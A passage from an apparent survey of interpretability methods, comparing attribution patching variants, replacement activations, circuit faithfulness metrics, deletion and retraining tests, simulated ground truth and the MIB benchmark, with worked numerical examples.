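(replacement activation of u − original activation of u) · ∂m/∂(input of v)

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates what would happen if component v received the replacement activation of component u while all other components received u's original activation. Zhang and Wang found that EAP scored all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 Small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds.

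EAP has the same problems as a single gradient, so a variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, credits the variant to Hanna and colleagues and applies it with five steps to Gemma-2-2B, which has more than 79,000 connections. According to Zhang and Wang, EAP-IG moves all activations towards their replacements at once, so five steps need five forward and five backward passes regardless of the number of components. Moving one head at a time in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt for ten steps, and about 25 days per task on one GPU.

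Moving all activations together takes less compute than moving them one at a time, but it gives different answers when components interact. Suppose the output is m = a·b, both activations are 1, and both replacements are 0. Patching a alone changes the output by −1, and so does patching b alone. IG for one component at a time gives the same two results. If both activations move together, the average gradient for each is 1/2, so each gets a score of −0.5. These scores add up to −1, the effect of patching both, but more integration steps won't bring either score closer to −1, so the gap is not an approximation error. Sun describes EAP-IG with a path for one component, so readers can't always tell from the name which quantity a paper reports.

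Zhang and Wang found a similar mismatch with GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues that changes how gradients pass through the softmax. GIM is meant to find a set of connections that together reproduce the network's behaviour. For the five most important heads, its error was larger than attribution patching's in 12 of 13 comparisons. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, the error was 54.71 percent for GIM and 18.07 percent for attribution patching. On a broader set of attention heads in Pythia-410M, GIM had the smaller error, 2.6 percent against 4.4 percent, so even for single heads, the more accurate method depends on which heads are measured.

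A method can be wrong about single components and still be useful for finding a circuit. In the two-input example by Shrikumar and colleagues, removing either input alone has an exact effect of 0. If we treat the inputs as components, a method that scores each −0.5 is wrong about both interventions. But a circuit that leaves out every component with an exact effect of 0 would leave out both, and the output would fall from 1 to 0.

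## Experiments that change the replacement activation, the prompts or the sample

The result of exact patching depends on the replacement activation, much as IG scores depend on the baseline. For min(x1, 1) + 0.3·x2 at (2, 1), replacing x1 with 0 lowers the output by 1. Replacing x1 with its average over a set of prompts leaves the output unchanged if that average is 1.5.

### Zero, mean, noise and another prompt

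Researchers can replace an activation with zero, a mean or the activation from another prompt, and they sometimes use noise instead. To use noise, they add random numbers to the embeddings of the important tokens, run the network, and use the resulting activation as the replacement.

Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, because an activation of zero has no special meaning. But either constant can be a value that the component never takes. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score answers by how much people would prefer them, still offers zero as an option, with a warning that it can produce activations unlike those in normal runs. If noise is used instead and is slightly too weak, the network may still give the right answer.

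Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend taking the replacement activation from another prompt, because the researcher can then choose which difference to study, such as the landmark or the language in the Colosseum example. Replacing a component's activation has no effect if it is the same in both runs, just as IG assigns zero attribution to a pixel that equals its baseline.

For the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", each change of names tests something else:

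| Names in the other prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | where the network represents the names |
| John and Mary … Mary | which name is the indirect object, and its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | the fact that a name occurs twice |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, keep to a constant but choose it by a stated criterion. They use the constant that does the least damage on average:

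a* = the value of a that minimizes E[loss with the activation set to a]

Here E is the average over prompts. Suppose an activation a is 0 on half of the prompts and 4 on the other half. The network outputs min(a, 1), which is 0 or 1. Let the loss be the squared change in the output.

| Replacement | Output on every prompt | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean, 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Optimal, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

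A constant carries no information about which kind of prompt the network has received, so some loss is unavoidable, and here it is 0.25. Replacing the activation with zero or the mean doubles that loss, because the output is then completely wrong on half of the prompts. The criterion determines which constant to use, but the researcher still chooses the loss and the prompts. The optimal constant can also be unrealistic. Here it is 0.5, a value the activation never takes.

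### Why the direction matters

A clean prompt produces the behaviour under study, and a corrupted prompt is an altered version that doesn't. Noising puts an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising puts an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that the two directions can give opposite results. Suppose components a and b are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one. An OR gate, which needs only one of them, outputs max(a, b), and an AND gate, which needs both, outputs min(a, b). Both gates output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

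| Patching a alone | OR: max(a, b) | AND: min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Noising | output stays at 1 | output falls from 1 to 0 |
| Denoising | output rises from 0 to 1 | output stays at 0 |

Patching b alone gives the same results. Noising therefore misses both components of the OR gate, and denoising misses both components of the AND gate. Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while denoising tests whether restoring it is sufficient.

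If the output depends on an AND gate, a component can carry half of the necessary information and still have no effect when it is patched alone. An unchanged output therefore doesn't always mean that the relevant information was elsewhere, although *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts patching for non-experts, interprets it that way.

A later component that combines the outputs of earlier ones acts something like an AND gate. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already includes the effects of the earlier components.

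Real networks also have something like OR gates, because some attention heads are backups that start doing a task when another head stops. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backups make up for about 70 percent of the lost effect. If a head normally adds 2 to a logit, noising it would then lower the logit by only 0.6. That figure is correct for the effect of removing the head, but it understates what the head contributes in an ordinary run.

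### Corruption methods and output measures

Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of these choices in 2023. They tested only denoising, and they corrupted prompts either with noise or by swapping a key token for a similar one. In one experiment, they patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL in groups of five, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, the effects had a clear peak around layer 16, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that the network recalls facts there. Over several group sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped tokens. In some arithmetic tasks, however, the swapped tokens gave the sharper peak.

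They also looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses for indirect-object identification. Kevin Wang and others had already described a circuit for this task, which gave Zhang and Nanda a list to compare with. They corrupted the second "John" in 500 prompts, by adding noise or by changing it to "Mary", and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. These are the results when the output measure is the probability of the correct name:

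| Type of head | In the known circuit | Found with a swapped token | Found with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate token | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Induction | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Adding noise and swapping tokens each found 6 of the 13 heads, with at most four in common. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal operation as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the name movers, which copy a name to the output, gave 0.58 of their attention to "Mary". With noise, they gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which control the name movers, recovered the full logit difference after a token swap but only about half of it after noise.

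The output measure also affects which heads are found. A negative name mover lowers the score of the correct name, so restoring its clean activation should make the output worse. After a token swap, however, the probability of the correct name is only 0.03, so it can't fall by more than that. Zhang and Nanda set the threshold for finding a negative head at a fall of 0.027, so when they used probability they missed one of the two negative heads, which produced a fall of 0.022. They found it with the logit difference, which has no such lower limit.

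The choice of which token to corrupt can matter more than either of these. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the name movers, but almost every technique found all three when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the other two names instead.

Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting prompts by swapping tokens and measuring a patch's effect with the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer the logit difference, but they advise using several measures because it can rise when a patch only damages the network. In a corrupted run, the wrong answer usually has a higher logit than the right one, so damage that lowers the wrong answer's logit can look like a partial recovery.

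### Scores for whole circuits

To test a circuit, researchers usually replace the activations of everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices that define such a test:

- how finely to divide the network, for instance into layers, heads or neurons;
- whether to patch components or the connections between them;
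- the replacement activation;
- whether to patch all token positions or only some;
- the direction of the patch;
- whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared earlier studies and found that each differed from all the others in at least one of these choices, and that small changes in the method can greatly alter a circuit's faithfulness score. For example, suppose someone proposes a circuit for the AND gate that contains only a. If b gets its corrupted activation of 0, the output is 0 and the circuit seems to explain nothing. If b gets its mean activation of 0.5, the output is 0.5 and the same circuit seems to explain half of the behaviour.

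### Circuits from resampled prompts

Zero and mean replacement give different results because they measure the effects of different interventions, so adding more prompts won't remove the disagreement. But two circuits can also differ when the intervention and the output measure are the same. The difference may come from sampling noise, since every study uses a limited number of prompts, or the network may use different components for differently phrased prompts.

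Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary. Even with exact patching of single connections in GPT-2 Small, a connection's effect varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, which is an approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

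An average over many prompts can be reliable even when scores vary between prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean and the prompts are independent, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.5/√100, or 5 percent of the mean. But choosing a circuit means keeping only the connections that score above a cutoff, so a small error can change whether a connection near the cutoff is included.

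Méloux and colleagues compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with ten connections each have an index of 9/11, or 0.82, if they share nine, and 8/12, or 0.67, if they share eight. The researchers also measured circuit error, the fraction of prompts on which the circuit and the full network give different answers.

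The experiments used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and changed the prompts in three ways. The first, the bootstrap, draws prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed. The second generates new datasets of the same kind, and the third paraphrases the prompts. The paraphrasing experiment left out the subject-verb agreement task, so the table also gives averages over the five combinations of model and task that all three experiments cover.

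| Change | Jaccard index, all cases | Jaccard index, five shared cases | Circuit error, all cases | Circuit error, five shared cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Averaged over all cases, circuits from paraphrased prompts have half the error of circuits from new datasets. Most of that gap disappears when only the shared cases are compared, because the Llama circuits for subject-verb agreement were wrong on about three quarters of the prompts.

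The low overlap under the bootstrap is harder to explain, because resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than generating new prompts did. For Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect object task, the circuit error was 0.66 with the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets. A gap this large suggests that the experiments differed in more than how they sampled prompts, so the bootstrap figures may overstate sampling noise.

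Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose an average Jaccard index above 0.8, over at least 100 bootstrap samples, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Of their eight combinations, only GPT-2 Small on subject-verb agreement reaches it, with an index of 1.00. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the EAP-IG circuit for this case has only one connection, which makes stability easy to achieve.

They also changed the settings while keeping the data fixed. When the instruction-tuned Llama model had to continue a sentence with a later year, two settings of EAP-IG produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections. The circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet their circuit errors were almost the same, at 0.20 and 0.19. A researcher who used only one of these settings would have had no reason to suspect that such a different circuit does about as well.

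The methods agree much more on which connections to leave out than on which to include. Across 330 circuits found for the same task in GPT-2 Small with many different settings, only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit. About half of those 464 appeared in at least a tenth of the circuits, and only a handful appeared in more than four fifths.

### Reducing sampling noise

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, follow up on these results and separate the effects of resampling and rephrasing. They trace part of the instability under resampling to how EAP-IG averages gradients. EAP-IG moves the input in equal steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one and gives the gradient at every step the same weight, though an activation may change more in some steps than in others. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the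 activation moves in that step.

Their proof uses an example with two activations that contribute separately to the output. The first activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three equal steps of the input, and the gradient of the output with respect to it is 1, 0 and 1 in those steps. The second activation rises by 1 in every step, and the gradient with respect to it is always 1/3.

| Activation | Actual effect | CEAP | EAP-IG |
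|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2/3 | 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 |
| Second | 1 | 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 |

EAP-IG ranks the first activation higher although the second has the larger effect. (The paper's own EAP-IG scores are three times too large because of a slip in the integral, but the order is the same.)

Wu and colleagues then drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP circuits from different sets overlapped at least about as much as EAP-IG circuits did, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful. Stability alone is weak evidence that a circuit is right, because a method that always returned the same circuit would be perfectly stable.

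### Large errors on single prompts

A circuit can do well on average and terribly on some prompts. Wu and colleagues measure this with unfaithfulness:

unfaithfulness = |1 − (change in the circuit's output) / (change in the full network's output)|

Both changes are measured from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The best score is 0. In one group of similar sentences, most scores were low, but one was about 20. For that sentence, a circuit of 31 connections scored 0.267, while some larger circuits scored around 80.

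Wu and colleagues argue that such scores mostly come from dividing by a number close to zero. Suppose the network's output changes by 0.01 on one prompt and the circuit's by 0.21. The unfaithfulness is 20. On another prompt, the changes are 0.50 and 0.30, and the unfaithfulness is 0.4, although the circuit is off by 0.20 on both prompts. In their experiments, the worst scores also came mainly from prompts on which the network's output hardly changed.

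They therefore recommend adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing. This prevents a few tiny denominators from dominating the result, but it also lets errors cancel. The circuit is off by 0.20 on both prompts above, and neither method reflects this. The changes sum to 0.51 for both the circuit and the network, so the unfaithfulness is 0, while averaging the two separate scores gives 10.2.

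### Different components for different phrasings

Wu and colleagues also identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested subject-verb agreement but followed different templates, such as "The [noun] from the [noun]" and "The [noun] that the [noun]". In GPT-2 Small, the templates formed two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. This difference comes from the network, not the sample size, so adding more prompts wouldn't remove it.

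They say Méloux and colleagues found dramatically different circuits for paraphrased prompts, but the published average for that condition is 0.80, the highest of the three. Averaging over mixed phrasings may explain why the two studies give such different impressions. Suppose component a has an effect of 1 with one phrasing and 0 with another, and component b has the reverse. Over an even mixture of the two phrasings, both components have an average effect of 0.5, and a larger sample only makes these averages more stable. The circuit then contains a and b every time, although no single prompt uses both.

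The separation isn't always as sharp as in GPT-2 Small. Wu and colleagues also studied small models trained on computer code, with circuits that contained about 5 percent of all connections. When an ordinary model had to close a quotation with the right mark, its circuits for different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, which means they share a little over half of their connections if they are equal in size. Random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.03.

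Researchers trained a model with most of its weights set to zero, hoping this might force it to use one circuit for every phrasing. As the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, the index for the quotation task rose from 0.31 to 0.34, still below the ordinary model's. Circuits for unrelated tasks also overlapped more, so the model may have reused the same components for everything.

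A circuit found with one phrasing may fail with another. Wu and colleagues took a circuit found for a sentence about senators and tested it on one about teachers. On the teacher sentence, the probability of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect form was 0.12 for the full network, 0.07 for the sentence's own circuit and −0.22 for the senator circuit. These figures show that the senator circuit failed to transfer, but they don't establish Wu and colleagues' conclusion that it pushed the output in the wrong direction. Everything outside the circuit keeps its activations from the corrupted prompt, which calls for the other verb form, so even a circuit with no effect could leave the difference negative.

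Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because a task can be phrased in endless ways. But many phrasings could share a few circuits, and the templates in GPT-2 Small fell into only two groups. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task by the network's behaviour instead, as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. Researchers would then need a way to tell which phrasings use the same circuit, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no principled method exists yet.

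## Tests by removal and tests with known answers

An independent standard could settle which of two disagreeing methods is right. Randomization tests can't provide one, because a score can depend on the model's weights and still be wrong. Researchers have therefore tried removing the features a method ranks highest and measuring how far the model's output falls. They have also built test cases with known answers.

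### The deletion test

The deletion test starts from a method's ranking of the features for one input. The researcher removes the top feature and records the output, then removes the next one as well, and continues until none are left:

deletion score = f(top feature removed) + f(top two removed) + … + f(all removed)

In the deletion test, a low score is good because it means the output fell early. The insertion test instead starts with every feature removed and restores them from the top of the ranking, so a high score is good.

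The choice of fill, the value that replaces a removed feature, can decide the result. For min(x1, 1) + 0.3·x2 at (2, 1), IG from (0, 0) ranks x1 first, while IG from (1.5, 0) ranks x2 first. These are the deletion scores of the two rankings when the fill is one baseline or the other:

| Fill | x1 removed first | x2 removed first | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 | 1 + 0 = 1 | x1 first |
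| (1.5, 0) | 1.3 + 1 = 2.3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | x2 first |

Each fill favours the ranking from the baseline equal to it, and for linear functions this always happens. If f = Σ wᵢxᵢ and the fill is r, removing feature i lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which is exactly the IG score from baseline r. The deletion score is lowest when the features that cause the largest falls are removed first, so no method can beat IG with a baseline equal to the fill. Anyone who uses deletion to find the best baseline must first choose a fill, and for a linear function the fill determines which baseline that is.

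In a nonlinear network, a baseline is less certain to score well just because it matches the values that the test uses to replace removed features. Haug and colleagues found that uniform noise was a poor baseline for tabular data, even though their test also replaced removed features with noise.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how the choice of fill affects deletion scores. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, using over 2,000 images and changing only the fill. The eleven fills included black, the average colour of the dataset or of the image, random noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed greatly from one fill to another. It also changed greatly for a vision transformer tested with nine fills. A researcher who wanted a particular method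 to rank first could therefore look for a fill that favours it.

Picard and colleagues also prove that, for linear functions, gradient×input, IG from zero and two methods that mask parts of the input give the best rankings when the test replaces pixels with zero. They then considered adding random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel instead of replacing it. This raises the pixel by 0.5 on average, so the average change in output is 0.5·wᵢ whatever the pixel's original value. The best order therefore depends only on the weights.

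They conclude that the plain gradient is then optimal, but removing the features with the largest weights first gives the worst deletion score, because the noise raises the output wherever the weight is positive. The gradient's order would be optimal if the fill darkened every pixel by the same amount. The main point still holds, because a pixel's value affects the best order under one fill but not the other.

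### Fills that leave information behind

The rankings that insertion produced for ResNet50 changed much less with the fill, but Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading. They measured how unusual each partly filled image was for the network by comparing the network's internal activations for that image with those for the nearest training image. On average, 80 percent of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it.

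This makes sense because insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill. A method can score well by restoring a recognisable picture in a few steps, even if it doesn't find the pixels that mattered in the original photograph. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more stable measure. When Picard and colleagues tried this with ten fills and twelve methods, the ranking still depended on the fill.

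A good fill should remove the information in a pixel without making the image unlike the training data. None of the existing fills did both. The more a fill lowered the logits, the further it moved the images from the training data. Most fills also weren't neutral to the network, which often predicted some class with confidence when given an image made entirely of fill.

A generative model could fill the deleted region with realistic content, but this can put back the feature the test was supposed to remove. Suppose a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it. The attribution method correctly ranks the snow first, the researcher deletes it, and the generative model fills the region with snow again. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the correct method gets a bad score.

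Picard and colleagues propose a separate fill for each network. They search for an image that brings all activations in the network's second-to-last layer to zero, so that the logits come only from the constants the last layer adds. This fill removed more information than other fills that made images equally strange. But it depends on zero activation meaning no information, much as a black baseline depends on a black pixel meaning nothing is there. The test is also still circular, because deletion with this fill will tend to favour attributions computed from a similar reference image.

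### Removing features and retraining

The output may fall after a deletion because the network needed the missing pixels, or because the altered image is unlike those it was trained on. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection to deletion tests, as Picard and colleagues report, and proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") as an alternative. The researcher removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images containing the fill, a loss of accuracy is better evidence that useful information is gone.

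However, ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, while the scores explain the original one. Suppose the original network outputs the reading of x1, one of the two thermometers that always show the same reading. A correct method ranks x1 first. If the researcher removes x1 and retrains, the new network can use x2 and be just as accurate. A method that wrongly ranked x2 first would get the same result, since the new network could then use x1. ROAR can't be used to distinguish the two methods because it measures how much information the remaining features carry about the answer, not which features the original network used.

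The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a method marks exactly the strokes of a handwritten 7, removing them leaves a gap shaped like a 7, and the new network can learn to classify the digit from the gap. The method would then score poorly because it found the right pixels so precisely. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since it requires training a new network for every combination of method and share of removed pixels.

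### Simulated data with known effects

Researchers can avoid removal altogether by generating the data themselves. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, created tables from the formula

Y = β₀ + β₁·g(X₁) + … + βₚ·g(Xₚ) + noise

where g is linear, piecewise linear or has jumps, and the coefficients β set the strength of each feature. The known answer for feature j in a given case is its effect, βⱼ·g(xⱼ). They trained networks on the data, computed attribution scores for 1,000 new cases, and correlated each feature's scores with its known effects. In their main comparisons they used 12 features and repeated each setting 200 times.

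| Method | Baseline | Correlation with the known effects |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | none | around zero for continuous features, often negative for binary ones |
| Gradient×input | zero | high for linear effects, much lower for nonlinear ones |
| IG, DeepLIFT | mean of each feature | high in all settings |
| Expected gradients, DeepSHAP | many cases from the data | high in all settings, and best for weaker effects |

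The gradient fails because of how it is defined. If a feature's effect is 2x, the slope is 2 for every value of x, so it doesn't change with the effect.

The choice of known answer matters as much as the choice of method. In another simulation by Koenen and Wright, only ten of 20 features affected the outcome, and the methods had to rank those ten at the top for each case. The gradient now did almost perfectly for linear effects and for categorical features, while IG and DeepLIFT from the feature means did clearly worse. When a relevant feature is at its mean, IG from the mean gives it a score near zero, but the gradient still gives it the full slope. The gradient therefore succeeds when the known answer is whether a feature matters at all and fails when it is the size of the feature's effect in one case, although both answers are true of the same formula.

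Koenen and Wright conclude that methods disagree mainly because they use different baselines. They measure the correlation between a feature's scores and its known effects. This is well suited to finding agreement between methods with different baselines, because adding a constant to a feature's scores doesn't change the correlation. Suppose a feature's effect equals its value, and it takes the values 1, 2 and 3. IG from zero gives scores of 1, 2 and 3, while IG from the mean gives −1, 0 and 1. Both sets of scores correlate perfectly with the known effects, although the value 2 scores 2 in the first set and 0 in the second. Researchers can use the simulation to confirm that both sets follow the effect, but not to determine which baseline is right.

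The formula also has no interactions, which are the main source of disagreement between methods that share a baseline. With the same baseline, IG and the Shapley value can't disagree about such a formula the way they do about x1·x2², where the features interact. The simulations therefore support the claim about baselines only for nearly additive problems. Koenen and Wright list interactions and correlated features among the things they left out.

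Methods with a zero baseline also did worse on nonlinear effects when the features weren't centred on zero, and using the feature means as the baseline fixed this. In an exactly additive function, changing the baseline would only shift the scores by a constant and leave the correlation unchanged, so the drop probably comes from how the trained networks behave around a baseline far from the data.

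A more general limit is that the formula describes the data, while a network trained on a few thousand cases only approximates it. Koenen and Wright expected even a good method to recover weak effects less accurately, since noise makes them harder for the network to learn. A low correlation can therefore mean either that the method is wrong or that it correctly describes a network that missed the effect. The network could differ from the formula much more when features are correlated, because it can then predict well from a feature that has no effect in the formula.

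### Known equations of motion

Higgs and colleagues derived their known answers from a physics model, the Lorenz-63 equations, which determine every future state of the system. They could therefore work out from the equations alone how a forecast depends on its inputs. They calculated separate reference answers for the gradient, for methods with a built-in baseline such as gradient×input, and for methods where the user chooses the baseline, such as IG and SHAP.

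One of the equations illustrates why a single reference wouldn't do:

rate of change of z = x·y − (8/3)·z

At x = 2, y = 3 and z = 3, the rate is 6 − 8 = −2. With no network and no approximation involved, the methods still give different scores:

| Method | x | y | z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | −2.67 | 2.33 |
| Gradient×input | 6 | 6 | −8 | 4 |
| IG from zero | 3 | 3 | −8 | −2 |

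Gradient×input counts the product x·y twice, once for each factor, while IG splits it between them. All nine scores are calculated correctly from a known equation, so knowing the equation doesn't make one row the true explanation. Higgs and colleagues likewise conclude that the families of methods measure different things and don't approximate a single right answer.

They also trained a network with three hidden layers to forecast the system 0.25 time units ahead. It explained 99.99 percent of the variance in test data. Even so, its sensitivities and attributions could differ most from the physical references in places where its forecasts were best.

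Accurate outputs don't guarantee accurate slopes. For example, a function that zigzags between 0 and 0.01 with slopes of 1 and −1 is never more than 0.01 away from the flat line at zero, which has a slope of 0.

An attribution may therefore differ from the physical reference because of what the network has learned. Higgs and colleagues draw this conclusion when they warn that forecasting skill doesn't show that what a model has learned is physically realistic. Their statement for general readers instead suggests that explanations can be least reliable where the forecasts are best. But an attribution that reveals the network's wrong slopes is a reliable explanation of the network, even though it is a poor guide to the weather. Testing the method itself would require a reference computed from the network.

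### Transformers with a built-in circuit

Researchers usually have no formula to compare results with when they study the internal components of a language model. InterpBench provides a collection of small transformers with known circuits. Each was trained to carry out a circuit chosen in advance and to keep the other components from affecting the output. A researcher can run a method on such a model and count how many of the circuit's components it finds.

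Testing on a model trained to contain a known circuit comes closer to a known answer about the network itself than simulated data does, but the answer is a list of components, not a set of scores. If the circuit contains an OR gate, for example, noising either input component alone has no effect, so a method that correctly reports this would miss both. Success on such models may also not carry over to ordinary models, which have backup heads and other components with overlapping functions because they weren't trained to keep their circuits separate.

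### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares methods on trained language models whose full circuits nobody knows. It covers twelve combinations of model and task, with four models ranging from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B and tasks that include indirect-object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

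In place of a known circuit, MIB uses what amounts to an insertion test for components. The researcher keeps the k components with the highest scores and replaces the activations of all the others with those from a counterfactual prompt, which calls for a different answer. If m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the counterfactual one, the faithfulness of the circuit is

faithfulness(k) = [m(top k kept) − m(none kept)] / [m(all kept) − m(none kept)]

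The main measure, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the curve of faithfulness as the circuit grows from 0.1 percent of the components to all of them. Circuits that matched the full network at every size would score almost exactly 1. A random ranking scores about 0.25 because its faithfulness stays near 0 until the circuit contains half of the components and then rises to 1, which gives an area of 0.5 × 0.5.

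Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, ran IG and gradient×input on the same components with the same pairs of prompts. Gradient×input, with the difference between the two activations in place of the activation itself, is attribution patching apart from the sign. Any difference between the methods therefore comes from where they take the gradient, not from the baseline. These are CPR scores on MIB's validation data:

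| Model and task | Gradient×input | IG, 5 steps | IG, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect objects | 0.25 | 1.29 | 1.54 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect objects | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, addition | 0.26 | 0.48 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.38 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B, easy science questions | 1.22 | 1.29 | 1.50 |
| Average of all twelve | 0.46 | 0.82 | 1.30 |

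IG's performance depends heavily on the number of steps. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, IG does no better than a random ranking with five steps, but scores 1.37 with ten. Using thirty steps brings no further improvement on average, with a score of 1.29.

The result for GPT-2 Small seems to conflict with Zhang and Wang's finding that attribution patching recovers 95 percent of the top 20 attention heads for the same task. The difference may come from the MLP layers (the layers of neurons that alternate with the attention layers), which MIB also ranks. A circuit that leaves out one indispensable MLP layer could fail even if the method ranks the heads well. Arora and colleagues found that weak gradient methods disagreed with their own method's rankings of MLP layers but not of attention heads. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also measured a near-zero correlation between attribution patching and exact patching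 for the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, which fits this explanation.

The gap between IG and gradient×input depends on the task. In further tests on Llama-3.1-8B, IG scored 1.25 and gradient×input 1.21 on one subject-verb agreement task, and both scored 1.10 on a simpler one. On an addition task, IG scored 1.20 and gradient×input scored 0.14, below the 0.17 for a random ranking.

### What a high CPR means

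Arora and colleagues point out that half of the area CPR measures comes from circuits with more than half of the components, so small circuits, which are usually the interesting ones, hardly count. They therefore add a measure called compactness, which is how often a circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the counterfactual one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Going from 0.1 to 1 percent of the components then counts as much as going from 10 to 100 percent.

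Two methods can score almost the same on one measure and very differently on the other. When Arora and colleagues ranked individual MLP neurons on the addition task, IG and gradient×input had nearly the same CPR (0.99 and 1.00), but their compactness was 0.51 and 0.27. Judged by compactness, IG is much better at finding small circuits that still get the answer right.

The other flaw is that faithfulness has no upper limit. IG with ten steps scores 1.30 on average, which means that its circuits favor the right answer more strongly, on average, than the full network does. This can happen when a method gives its lowest ranks to components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small. The full network uses those components, but leaving them out raises the score.

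Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues propose, leads the official MIB leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a ranking of components by training. At each step it picks a circuit size at random, partly replaces the activations of lower-ranked components, and adjusts the components' scores to increase the logit difference, which is nearly the quantity that MIB measures.

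When the method ranks the connections of GPT-2 Small on indirect-object identification, its CPR on the validation data is 10.59. This means that the circuits' preference for the right answer is, on average, more than ten times as strong as the network's. Such circuits are very good at the task but describe the strength of the network's preference poorly, so a measure of distance from 1 would penalise them.

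On MIB, exact measurements can even score below approximate ones. Arora and colleagues also ranked components by exact patching, one component at a time. The twelve CPR scores average about 1.15 with noising, below IG's 1.30, and about 0.28 with denoising, close to the score of a random ranking. MIB replaces many components at once, so when components interact, the ranking that predicts the effect of single replacements can differ from the ranking that yields the best circuit.

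## Whether attribution scores can be neutral observations

When two researchers disagree about what a network does, they want evidence they can both accept. Removal tests and tests with known answers don't automatically provide it, because someone has to choose what replaces the removed features or decide what counts as the known answer. Attribution scores could serve as shared evidence if they were neutral observations, meaning that people could determine what the scores mean without assuming any of the disputed hypotheses.

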